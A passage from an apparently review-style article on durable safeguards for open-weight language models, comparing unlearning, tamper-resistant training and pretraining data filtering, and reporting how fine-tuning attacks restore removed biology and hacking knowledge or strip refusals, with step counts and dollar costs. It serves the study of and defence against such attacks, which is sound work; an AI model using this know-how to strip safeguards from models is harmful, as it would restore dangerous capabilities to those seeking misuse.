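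In the language and arithmetic tests, models treated with the strongest version of UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and required 60 to 80 per cent as much computing. For a leading model, that could still cost more than a hundred million dollars. UNDO may save more on sorting the data, because it needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining text. Developers who already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones could add unlearning beforehand at little extra cost.

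UNDO worked less well on dangerous knowledge. It slowed recovery on the WMDP tests in Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, but the model's MMLU score fell by nearly 5 per cent, and other methods offered a similar balance of safety and usefulness. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, because their budget limited distillation to 0.015 per cent as much text as Google had used in pretraining. That is plausible, but confirming it would require a much larger run.

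### The strongest results so far

Other researchers have tried to make unlearning more precise instead of starting again with new weights. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) argue that earlier methods failed because they disrupted general features that harmful and harmless abilities share, and fine-tuning easily restores those features. CIR removes the shared features from each update, so training changes only what is specific to the unwanted facts. Sondej and Yang report that unlearning with CIR was more than 30 times as robust as with earlier methods.

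Xiao and colleagues added their own method, minor component unlearning (MCU), which targets the minor directions that further training is slow to restore. They used Deeb and Roger's test on Llama-3.1-8B. Before unlearning, the model scored 64.0 per cent on their version of WMDP-Bio and 65.1 per cent on MMLU. "Breaking" in the table is a method related to circuit breaking.

| Method | MMLU after unlearning | WMDP-Bio after unlearning | WMDP-Bio after retraining |
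|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 45.5 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| Breaking | 58.7 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| Breaking with CIR | 64.8 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| Breaking with CIR and MCU | 64.5 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

The full combination left the model scoring close to chance even after retraining, and lowered its general knowledge score by less than a point. Most of the improvement came from CIR, so these figures are a useful outside check on Sondej and Yang's work. On the cybersecurity questions MCU contributed more, cutting the score after retraining from 37.2 to 31.6 per cent. It also reduced recovery in two models from other companies, Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B. The comparison with RMU is less informative, because RMU lowered this model's MMLU score by almost 20 points but lowered Zephyr's by only 1.5 in Li's tests.

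These results are far better than any from 2024, but the task was easier than a developer's would be. Xiao and colleagues made the model forget the same facts they later tested. A developer who wants to remove knowledge of a dangerous field has to cover facts that nobody has listed. Sondej and Yang say good data for this are scarce because existing collections are mostly harmless text. Xiao's team also tested its own method, and mainly against one kind of retraining. RMU and circuit breaking also looked strong in their inventors' tests, until other researchers attacked them.

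Results elsewhere in 2026 were weaker. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) introduced another method, K-FADE, and found that neither K-FADE nor the older methods tested withstood 200 steps of fine-tuning. K-FADE is still useful to a company that keeps its weights private and lets customers fine-tune the model through its own service, because the company can reapply the same unlearning update with little compute after each customer's training. Doing so lowered WMDP-Bio scores even in models fine-tuned directly on the dangerous material. The developer of an open-weight model cannot reapply the update to copies that others have fine-tuned.

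## Models trained to resist later fine-tuning

Most unlearning methods train a model to behave well at release but do nothing to control how further training changes it. Some researchers have tried to plan for that training by simulating attempts to restore the dangerous knowledge during development, then adjusting the weights until those attempts fail. Tse and colleagues describe the aim as making a safeguard about as hard to remove as the model would be to retrain. For a leading model, that would raise the cost of removing the safeguard from a few dollars to many millions.

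In 2023 Peter Henderson and colleagues proposed "self-destructing models", which would resist learning harmful tasks, and tested the idea on an older type of language model. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known successor, TAR (tampering attack resistance). TAR was the method in Che and colleagues' comparison that resisted tampering but left the model barely able to write fluent text.

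### Rehearsing the attack

TAR begins with a model that has already been through ordinary unlearning. The training program copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on dangerous material for 64 steps, as an attacker might. It then adjusts the original model's weights in a way that would have made the attack less successful, while keeping the model's behaviour on harmless text close to what it was. In the main experiments, the program repeated this cycle 750 times.

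The training therefore has two levels. On the inner level, a simulated attacker changes the weights to get better at the dangerous material. On the outer level, the developer changes the weights from which the attacker starts, so that the attack ends badly. In simplified notation, the developer minimises

L(θ) = λ₁ × average over attacks A of R(A(θ)) + λ₂ × L(retain, θ).

Here θ stands for the weights the developer will release, and A(θ) for those weights after attack A. R is low if the attacked model still lacks the dangerous knowledge, and L(retain, θ) is low if the released model works normally on harmless text. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between these two goals. TAR measures whether the model lacks the dangerous knowledge after the attack, at A(θ), whereas ordinary unlearning measures this at θ.

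Solving this exactly would mean tracing how a small change in θ affects every later step of the attack, which takes too much computing for a model with billions of weights. TAR uses an approximation:

A(θ) = θ + δ,

where δ is the total change that the attack made to the weights. The program treats δ as fixed, calculates which adjustment would make θ + δ safer, and applies the same adjustment to θ.

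The choice of R mattered a great deal. Henderson's method tried to make the attacker's errors as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues used that target, the errors rose sharply at the start of the simulated attack but soon fell again, so an attacker could get past the defence by continuing to train. They did better by aiming for maximum uncertainty, where the attacked model treats every possible next token as equally likely. With this target, the defence eventually stopped the simulated attacker from making progress at any of the 64 steps.

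The method assumes that attackers will not spend a large fraction of what pretraining cost, because for that much money they could train their own model without the limit.

### From thousands of steps to hundreds

An early version of the paper, from 2024, reported that TAR's safeguards survived thousands of steps of fine-tuning. The researchers tested 28 attacks, the longest of which ran for 5,000 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues later found two faults in their work, and the version they published in 2025 reported 26 attacks and referred to hundreds of steps.

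One weakness came from the training data. The harmless text that the model was supposed to keep contained a good deal of the biology it was supposed to lose, so it could still answer many of the dangerous questions if someone put them in a different format. The researchers cleaned the data and trained new models, which no longer had this weakness.

The other fault was in the tests. A fine-tuning program works through its examples in random order, and the order affects the result. A widely used software library had been overriding the researchers' random settings with a default, so the test attacks used only orders that had already come up during TAR's training. After correcting this, the researchers found that the outcome of a 1,000-step attack varied from run to run, but resistance was still consistent up to 500 steps.

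TAR's published results are much better than those of ordinary unlearning. TAR lowered the WMDP-Bio score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 70.5 to 28.1 per cent, and the score averaged 35.2 after the 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long. RMU lowered the same model's score to 31.2, but the attacks brought it back to 64.9. However, TAR reduced the model's general ability more. The score on the other subjects in MMLU fell from 67.3 to 54.7 per cent with TAR, and by less than two points with RMU.

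An average also overstates security, because an attacker needs only one method that works. The biology score stayed at 30 per cent or below in 18 of the 26 attacks, but it rose above 50 per cent in six, and the most successful attack raised it to 68 per cent, almost the score of the unprotected model.

Some of TAR's resistance came from training against particular attacks. One kind of attack had broken earlier versions, so Tamirisa and colleagues added it to the training, and the average score after such attacks fell from 58.7 to 29.7 per cent. A developer can fix a weakness this way only if someone finds it before release.

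Lawful users can still fine-tune a TAR model on unrelated subjects. Training on economics raised one model's economics score by five points and its WMDP-Bio score by only two. But when TAR blocks an attack, it also leaves the model poor at everything else. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable when the user is an attacker, but they warn that honest users could ruin their own models by accidentally training on forbidden material. A hospital that works on infectious diseases might have trouble keeping such material out of its data.

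### Repeating the tests

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested TAR and another defence, RepNoise. RepNoise trains a model to turn its internal representations of harmful questions into noise, and its inventors had reported that a protected model still refused more than 90 per cent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples. Qi and colleagues used only the kinds of attack that each defence was supposed to withstand, and made small changes to how they ran the tests.

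Repeating attacks with the examples in a different random order was enough to break both defences. The researchers repeated three of the original attacks on TAR five times each, changing only this order. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the WMDP-Bio score to about 45 per cent. In the repeats, the best run of each attack raised the score above 60 per cent. The original figures were within the range of the new ones, so they were accurate, but they came from runs in which the attacker was unlucky.

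The attacks succeeded more consistently with standard training software than with the inventors' own code, and slightly different settings also made them more consistent. Scores also depended on the format of the questions. The first TAR model scored about 25 per cent in the usual format, the same as guessing, but more than 45 per cent in another. The contaminated data caused this weakness.

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the TAR model on text that contained none of the knowledge it was meant to have lost. Its WMDP-Bio score largely recovered, so much of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The researchers suspect that TAR works mainly by making the first few steps of fine-tuning unstable.

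The side effects were worse than the original paper suggested. The repaired TAR model often answered even harmless questions, such as "What is microbiology?", with gibberish. Its score fell from 74.4 to 4.8 per cent on a test of school mathematics and from 54.7 to 21.1 per cent on a programming test. It also complied with more requests involving other kinds of harm. On one set of harmful requests, the share it answered rose from 4.3 to 18.8 per cent, perhaps because the extra training had weakened its tendency to refuse.

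Qi and colleagues objected mainly to broad claims. They accepted that TAR might make attacks harder in some cases, and they did not conclude that durable safeguards are impossible. They pointed to how laboratories certify safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and it does not cover other tools or longer attacks. They argued that developers should likewise state which changes to a model a safeguard is meant to survive. They also wanted developers to repeat each attack with different random orders, design attacks against the particular defence, and report the worst result as well as the average.

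Qi and colleagues' attacks on TAR lasted 1,000 steps, so they are clearer evidence against the early claim that it resisted thousands of steps than against the later claim of 500. The difference hardly matters for deterrence. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps cost tens of dollars, so even resistance to 5,000 steps would have been cheap to overcome. An attacker would probably spend more on finding settings that work.

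### TamperBench

Researchers developing defences had been choosing their own attacks and measures, so nobody could compare their results. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common test. It covers nine kinds of tampering, including two that imitate honest fine-tuning, and measures whether a model still refuses harmful requests. An automatic grader scores each reply from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was.

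For each pairing of model and attack, the program tried 40 different settings and kept the most harmful result. It excluded any result in which the model had lost more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, because otherwise an attack could look successful even if it had wrecked the model. When the researchers removed this rule, the most harmful version of one model scored only 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro, down from 59, and would have been of little use to anyone planning harm.

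At least one attack on each of the 21 models raised its harmfulness score above 0.74 and left its abilities mostly intact. Five of the 21 were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a defence built in. TAR did best of these, lowering the worst harmfulness score from the unprotected model's 0.88 to 0.76, but it also cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 45 to 18 per cent before any attack. Eight points of that loss came from failing to answer in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers.

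The researchers then themselves applied seven defences to three models of about eight billion weights. None withstood the full set of attacks. TAR lowered the average score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and made no difference on the other two. Two of the other defences ruined the Llama models' general abilities and still left them harmful after an attack.

Some defences did much better against a weaker attack, which used at most 64 steps and data that were only 2 per cent harmful. After the researchers tuned a defence called Booster for this attack, it cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a safeguard could help honest users whose data contain a few bad examples. It would not stop someone who set out to remove it, since forty training runs at tens of dollars each would cost a few thousand dollars at most.

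Most of the models TamperBench tested were small, although early trials on two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion weights, found them just as easy to tamper with. The published results cover only refusals, so they do not establish how well TAR prevents unlearned knowledge from returning, which was TAR's main purpose.

In a 2025 version of their review, cited by Hossain and colleagues, Casper and colleagues noted that inventors often claimed their methods could resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers found that the best methods lasted several hundred. In the 2026 version, they write that people have consistently undone the leading fine-tuning and unlearning methods within dozens of steps.

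### TamperTest

A test that looks at a model only before and after an attack cannot distinguish a limit that fails at step 50 from one that fails at step 400. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, therefore measure the model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack. At each step t they calculate

score(t) = safety(t) × capability(t).

Safety is the share of WMDP-Bio questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. Each score is safety multiplied by capability, so a model that is safe but useless scores low. The overall result, the tamper resistance integral, is the area under the curve of these scores. The published figures are all below 1, so they appear to be areas divided by the length of the attack, or average scores over the run.

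In an invented example, models A and B both score 0.6 on capability throughout fine-tuning. Their safety scores both fall from 0.7 to 0.4, but B's limit fails within the first 100 steps. Model C stays very safe but can do almost nothing.

| Step | A: safety × capability | B: safety × capability | C: safety × capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135 |
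| 100 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | 0.135 |
| 200 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.135 |
| 300 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.135 |
| 400 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.135 |
| 500 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.135 |
| Area ÷ 500 | 0.354 | 0.258 | 0.135 |

Averaging each pair of neighbouring scores, multiplying each average by 100 steps and adding the results gives the area. For A, the area is 42 + 42 + 39 + 30 + 24 = 177, and dividing by 500 steps gives 0.354. A and B would score the same on a before-and-after test.

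In the real results, TAR behaved like model C. It came last of 11 models, and the researchers give its score as 0.145 in one place and 0.161 in another. Its average safety was 0.917, but its average capability was only 0.144. The safety figure means it answered about 8 per cent of the biology questions correctly. Guessing would get 25 per cent right, so TAR must often have failed to give a usable answer.

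Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini came first with 0.358, although it has no special defence against tampering. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its carefully produced training data may be responsible, because other researchers have had success filtering dangerous material out of training data. The scoring formula may also explain the result. A model without any limit that gets 45 per cent of the WMDP-Bio questions right and has a capability of 0.65 would score 0.55 × 0.65, or about 0.36. A model can therefore score highly just by being good at general questions and mediocre at biology.

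The ranking is also approximate, because each test used only 100 questions. A version of Llama with a defence called latent adversarial training scored 0.321 and a similar model without it scored 0.316, a difference too small to mean much. A version with circuit breaking scored 0.297, lower than the undefended model.

### Longer rehearsals

TAR has to simulate a new attack for each adjustment to the weights, so rehearsing long attacks soon becomes too expensive. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduced a method called PATCHER that simulates a longer attack and uses the result many times. It records the total change δ that the attack made to the weights, then trains the model to minimise

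L = α × L(safe, θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L(safe, θ).

L(safe) is low when the model gives safe replies, so minimizing the formula trains the model to reply safely both with and without the attacker's changes, δ. α sets the balance between these two cases. After a number of training steps, the program simulates a new attack and replaces δ with the resulting changes.

The paper includes a mathematical argument for longer rehearsals. If the simulated attack has T(train) steps and the real one has T(test), the error E in the developer's estimate of how to adjust the weights has an approximate upper limit:

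E ≤ η × [a × T(test) + b × (T(test) − T(train))].

η is the size of each training step, and a and b depend on the model and the data. A 64-step rehearsal is 936 steps shorter than a real attack of 1,000 steps, while a 500-step rehearsal is 500 steps shorter, so the limit on the longer rehearsal's error is smaller. Using the same δ for many steps adds only a much smaller term in η². The argument assumes small training steps and the same data in the rehearsal and the real attack.

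PATCHER's main tests measured refusals in a model with only 1.5 billion weights. After fine-tuning on one harmful dataset, the model answered 18.2 per cent of the harmful requests in a standard test, compared with 56.0 per cent for the next best method. The paper's headline claim of a 67.5 per cent reduction comes from this result. With a different harmful dataset, the figures were 71.4 and 76.1 per cent, a reduction of only 6 per cent. An attacker can choose the dataset, so the smaller reduction is the better guide to security.

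TAR did worst in the same tests, at 91.2 per cent on the first dataset, perhaps partly because it was never especially good at preserving refusals. In Tamirisa and colleagues' own tests, a version of TAR designed to protect refusals still complied with 63.9 per cent of harmful requests after fine-tuning, compared with 72.5 per cent for the ordinary model.

### Making dangerous text hard to learn from

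Gradient sealing, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, tries to stop the model from learning the material at all. When a training program reads a piece of text, it calculates a gradient, which determines how far to adjust each weight. Many weights feed into small units called gates, which control how much of a signal passes through the network. For the weights of one gate, the gradient is

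g = c × φ′(u) × h,

where h is the signal coming in, u is the gate's total input and c depends on the rest of the network. φ′(u) is the slope of the gate's response. In the models tested, this slope is 0.5 when u is zero but very close to zero when u is −10. If dangerous text produces a very negative u, training on that text will hardly change the gate's weights.

To find the right gates, the developer briefly trains a throwaway copy of the model on sample dangerous text and notes where u rises most. The developer then returns to the original model and adds a penalty of

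max(0, u − τ)²

for each of those gates, where τ is a negative threshold. The penalty disappears once u falls below τ. Other terms suppress dangerous answers and preserve ordinary ability, as in unlearning.

The seal was only partial in practice. In a model with two billion weights, the average slope at the chosen gates fell by about 23 per cent on forbidden text the developer had not used, and by 11 per cent on ordinary text. The model could still learn economics about as well as an unprotected one.

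The researchers tested six Llama and Qwen models on facts about invented authors, which the models had never seen. The results depended heavily on whether the developer had guessed the attacker's data. Without sealing, the largest model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 90.9 per cent for reproducing the facts after five passes through the attacker's data. Sealing cut this to 45.1 per cent if the developer had trained against exactly the same facts. If the developer had used different facts about the same authors, the model scored 92.9 per cent, so sealing gave no protection. Sealing helped some smaller models in that harder test, but usually only slightly.

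For dangerous biology, the researchers tested one model, Zephyr-7B, with attacks of 150 steps. After 125 steps the sealed model scored 34.1 per cent on WMDP-Bio, compared with 65.4 for the unprotected model. A model treated with RMU scored almost the same, 34.8, and did slightly better than the sealed model on the other two biology measures. Yet Łucki and colleagues had brought an RMU-treated Zephyr-7B back to 61.6 per cent with only ten examples. The attack on the sealed model was evidently much weaker than ones already in use, so the test shows little about how sealing would hold up against a determined attacker.

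Other researchers have returned to Henderson's idea. *Fool's Gold* (2026) cites one recent method, SEAM, from the paper "Self-destructive language models". Resistance to fine-tuning may not be enough, because *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that some limits, including a self-destructive one, fail without any fine-tuning.

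## Language models never taught the dangerous material

Data filtering keeps dangerous material out of a model's training text. This should make the limit harder to reverse than one added by unlearning or tamper-resistant training, which both begin with a model that has already learned the material.

The most detailed public test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by researchers mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, some on unfiltered text and others on filtered versions of it. The filtering was meant to stop the models from learning biology relevant to weapons.

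### A word list and a classifier

Each model read 500 billion tokens of general web text, then 50 billion of higher-quality and more specialised material. That much text comes to hundreds of millions of documents, so the filter started with a check that takes very little computation. The researchers had a language model list technical terms from 24,453 biology documents that the makers of WMDP-Bio had collected. Documents with fewer than two of these terms went straight into the training data, including nearly 92 per cent of the web documents.

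The rest can go to a classifier, a small language model that the researchers trained to tell hazardous biology from other text. It estimates how likely each document is to be hazardous, and the filter removes documents that score above a set threshold. Running the classifier took 0.83 per cent as much computing as training the main model.

The researchers preferred removing too much to removing too little. For the web text, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, which was 8.42 per cent of the total. For one version of the model, they filtered the last 50 billion tokens the same way, removing 9.36 per cent of those documents. For a milder version, they used the classifier to identify and keep harmless documents that the word list had flagged, so they removed only 4.96 per cent.

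Much of the discarded text must have been ordinary biology and medicine, but the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and academic subjects other than biology. The researchers warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

### A test that rewards long answers

The unfiltered model answered about half of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, and the filtered models scored much closer to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. But O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, so nearly matching the unfiltered model requires no knowledge of biology.

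The researchers made two stricter versions of the test. The first leaves out every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. Filtering clearly helped on this version, though circuit breaking did better. The second has 1,076 questions and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, so the model cannot compare the answers' lengths or styles. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version.

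This flaw also affects the WMDP-Bio results for unlearning. If fine-tuning raises a model's score from 26 to 46 per cent, the model may have relearned some biology or may only have learned to favour long answers. Recoveries to more than 60 per cent are harder to explain by a preference for long answers alone.

### What 10,000 steps cost

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on the WMDP biology documents. The training covered the whole collection twice, running for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The models improved, but their scores stayed well below the unfiltered model's. Earlier defences had mostly failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles, which quickly undid circuit breaking, did nothing to restore the filtered models' biology knowledge.

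Ten thousand steps sounds like a long attack, but it was a cheap one. Each run took about 17 hours on two H200s, a type of Nvidia chip common in AI data centres, or 34 chip-hours. Downing (2026), in *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim*, gives a rental price of $13,200 a month for four of these chips. With about 730 hours in a month, the cost of a run is

$13,200 ÷ (4 × 730) ≈ $4.52 per chip-hour

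34 × $4.52 ≈ $154.

"Resistant" here means that the limit held against an attacker who spent about $154 on computing. When OpenAI tested its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, it assumed a much richer attacker, with a computing budget of at least $1 million (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). That would pay for about 6,500 runs like O'Brien's.

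O'Brien and colleagues concede that their attack was not very large in absolute terms, and that anyone who can manage 100 steps can probably manage several thousand more. They expect the data to be the greater obstacle. Their team had the documents ready-made, but the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create, over a thousand times the computing bill for one run. They suggest that a comparable collection could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help, and that dangerous material would be harder to assemble than a research stand-in. Nobody has measured how the effort of collecting such documents relates to how much a model learns from them.

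If the discarded web documents were of average length, the filter removed about 42 billion tokens, and the attacker also put back less than 1 per cent of that amount. Most of the discarded text was probably harmless, and someone with a narrow aim would need only a little of it. But the models still had plenty to learn when the test ended, and their scores might have kept rising with more documents.

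The researchers also tried something closer to a poisonous denaturant. They had a language model rewrite the WMDP documents with false biology and mixed the results into the last stage of training. The models seemed to relearn the true facts slightly more slowly, but their scores on dangerous biology often went up before any attack. The researchers suspect that the false documents still taught the models enough about the subject to guess better.

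### Documents supplied by the user

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. To measure how much this matters, O'Brien and colleagues wrote a test of 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The closed-book version gave the model only the question, while the open-book version added the abstract, which contained the answer. The filtered models did well on the open-book version.

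Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using abstracts it was given, so the two methods protect against different things. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models and gave them the abstracts, every combination of defences failed. This attack is realistic because anyone with enough documents to fine-tune a model can also show it those documents.

In 2025 the researchers played down the problem in a footnote. They reasoned that if a search tool could find the dangerous information, a person could use the same tool without the model, so the model would add little. O'Brien (2026) has since rejected that argument as a product of "the chatbot era of Summer 2025". O'Brien can already write code but still gets much more done by leaving a group of AI agents to run experiments day and night. By the same reasoning, a model that reads papers and carries out long tasks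 could help someone who already has the papers.

O'Brien, the paper's lead author, now thinks *Deep Ignorance* gave "a too rosy picture" and should have put more weight on how filtering fails. A robust open-weight model would have to resist both learning the dangerous material and reasoning about it when a user supplies it, and O'Brien says nobody yet knows how to build one. This considerably revises O'Brien's view of what the results mean for open-weight models, but it doesn't change the measurements.

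A company that keeps its weights private can benefit from a filtered model's ability to use supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could train one filtered model and give only approved users, such as virologists, access to a database of sensitive papers.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Removing whole documents is crude, because a harmless document may contain a few dangerous sentences. Models can learn even from very short passages, as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, did when it picked up some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore removed individual tokens and kept the rest of each document. Their models, which had 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while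 keeping biology.

They measured the effect as a slowdown in training:

slowdown = C(filtered) ÷ C(unfiltered).

The slowdown is C(filtered) / C(unfiltered), where C(filtered) is the computing used to train the filtered model and C(unfiltered) is what an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, removing documents produced a slowdown of about 30, and removing tokens produced one of more than 7,000. After token filtering, the model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computing. It scored close to chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in subjects outside biology and medicine.

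Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for models of proteins. This is encouraging because the leading models are larger still, but 1.8 billion weights is far fewer than the trillions in some of them.

The fine-tuning results were less impressive for document filtering, the kind O'Brien's team used. Rathi and Radford counted how many tokens of medical text a model had to be fine-tuned on before it could predict such text as well as the unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion weights, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, the unlearning method, while undoing token removal took 13 times as many.

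Rathi and Radford also tested the common worry that a model must be trained on dangerous material to learn to refuse questions about it. They trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The token-filtered model refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford think a model can easily detect that a subject is unfamiliar, and that this is enough for it to refuse.

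The worry is better founded for harmful behaviour such as abusive language. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which filtering out toxic text made models less resistant to some attempts to make them produce it. They suggest that filtering works better for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, than for behaviour that requires no special facts.

### Training against the removed text

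A filter throws away the documents it catches, but a developer can also use them during pretraining to push the model away from the subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, did this with medical text. In simplified form, an ordinary training step and a suppression step are

θ → θ − η × ∇L(kept text)

θ → θ + c × η × ∇L(removed text).

θ is the set of weights, η is the size of a step, and ∇L is the direction that increases the model's errors on the text. Ordinary steps move against that direction and suppression steps move with it, so suppression makes the model worse at medicine. After every 50 ordinary steps, the training program took one suppression step, with c setting its strength.

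The researchers' filter removed a fifth of the training text. They then measured how many million tokens of medical articles the resulting model had to train on before it could predict such articles as well as a model trained on the unfiltered text.

| Weights in the model | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering and RMU | Document filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
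| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, catching up was about 20 times as slow with suppression as with filtering alone, and this advantage grew steadily with model size. General ability barely changed. Performance in biology, the most closely related subject the researchers wanted to keep, fell somewhat more than with filtering alone. After a longer attack, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the filtered one, but it matched the token-filtered model.

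Both amounts of training are small. At the price per token of O'Brien's attack, 2.09 million tokens would cost about a dollar and 0.10 million about five cents, and models smaller than O'Brien's would cost even less to train. Filtering failed here after 100,000 tokens but held in *Deep Ignorance* after 305 million, most likely because this test measured how well a model predicts text and the other measured how well it answers questions. A model can pick up the vocabulary and style of medical articles from a few of them, and so predict the next word better, long before it has learned enough facts to answer questions. Text prediction is convenient for comparing methods, but it probably understates how long the useful knowledge takes to return.

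### What AI companies found

Anthropic tried filtering out information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that it lowered a medium-sized model's score on WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, with no significant loss in general knowledge, coding or prose. Since guessing scores 25 per cent, they describe this as a reduction of a third:

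(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33.

The formula is fair, but the unfiltered model contained so little dangerous knowledge that there was not much to remove. The company did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

Chen and colleagues also found that a good classifier does not guarantee a good filter. Of their six classifiers, a large model with written instructions about what counted as harmful was the most accurate on artificial documents. But when they used it to double-check a smaller classifier's choices, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on dangerous questions. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones. Anthropic later decided not to rely on filtering to prevent misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. Removing a narrow set of documents had little effect, and removing enough to matter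 would probably have made the models much less useful to scientists.

OpenAI's results were less favourable from the start. The company used a filter from GPT-4o to remove hazardous biology from the training data for gpt-oss, and roughly halved the amount of text from several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but whose biology data had not been halved. After they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. They concluded that filtering had brought no "easy wins", and added that an attacker might likewise gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology.

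This result contradicts *Deep Ignorance* less directly than it seems to. Important facts usually appear in many documents, so a large model could still learn most of them from half of a dataset. O'Brien's team tried to remove every relevant document. The comparison also involved two different models, whereas O'Brien and Anthropic each trained matched pairs. The result still suggests that moderate filtering achieves little in a capable model.

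The largest model with published filtering results is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, in the class of models with about three trillion weights. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training text and from the practice tasks on which the model learned by trial and error. The model scored 81.0 per cent on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures. The filtered model still did better than its predecessor.

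O'Brien calls these results "pretty weak", and the model still succeeds four times out of five. But Moonshot only wanted to avoid releasing a model that would extend the frontier of hacking ability, and a ten-point fall could be enough for that. Hacking is also harder to filter than virology, because finding a flaw in a program draws on the same skills as writing and repairing one, and Moonshot wanted to keep those skills.

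### Working out what was left out

Even a perfect filter might not keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. A reader of O'Brien's 2025 post announcing the results pointed out that a model with a good grasp of physics and chemistry might work out how to make a bomb from general principles, even if it had never read about one. The remaining text may also contain "shadows" of the missing knowledge, such as news reports, novels and descriptions of related experiments, which a capable model could piece together. If so, the only sure remedy would be to remove the underlying science or weaken the model's ability to reason, and few people would want such a model. Another reader thought a model so easily kept ignorant could not be very intelligent.

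The best reason to doubt that a model can reconstruct filtered material is that much dangerous knowledge consists of particular findings, such as how a certain virus behaved in a certain experiment. Nobody can deduce these from general biology. Someone had to do the experiment, and a model has to read the paper or a description of it. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' explanation of why filtering worked for biology, and the near-chance scores of their models on the strictest test. Rathi and Radford's results also support it. Reconstruction should become easier as models grow, but filtering had more effect on their larger models.

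But the same models are weak evidence about whether a model could derive the missing material by reasoning. They were small, and O'Brien's had not been trained to hold a conversation or work through a problem step by step. The objector conceded that the models of 2025 were poor at this but expected later ones to improve, and O'Brien now agrees that aggressive filtering "won't hold up as model capabilities improve". Reconstruction may also matter less than it seems, because a capable model with a search tool can look up the missing finding, which is much easier than deriving it.

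How much protection remains probably depends on the subject. If training leaves out the results of obscure experiments, the model will lack them until somebody supplies them. But a model that writes excellent software already has most of what it needs for hacking, even if it was never trained on examples, which may be why Moonshot's filter made so little difference.

### Keeping the knowledge in a removable part

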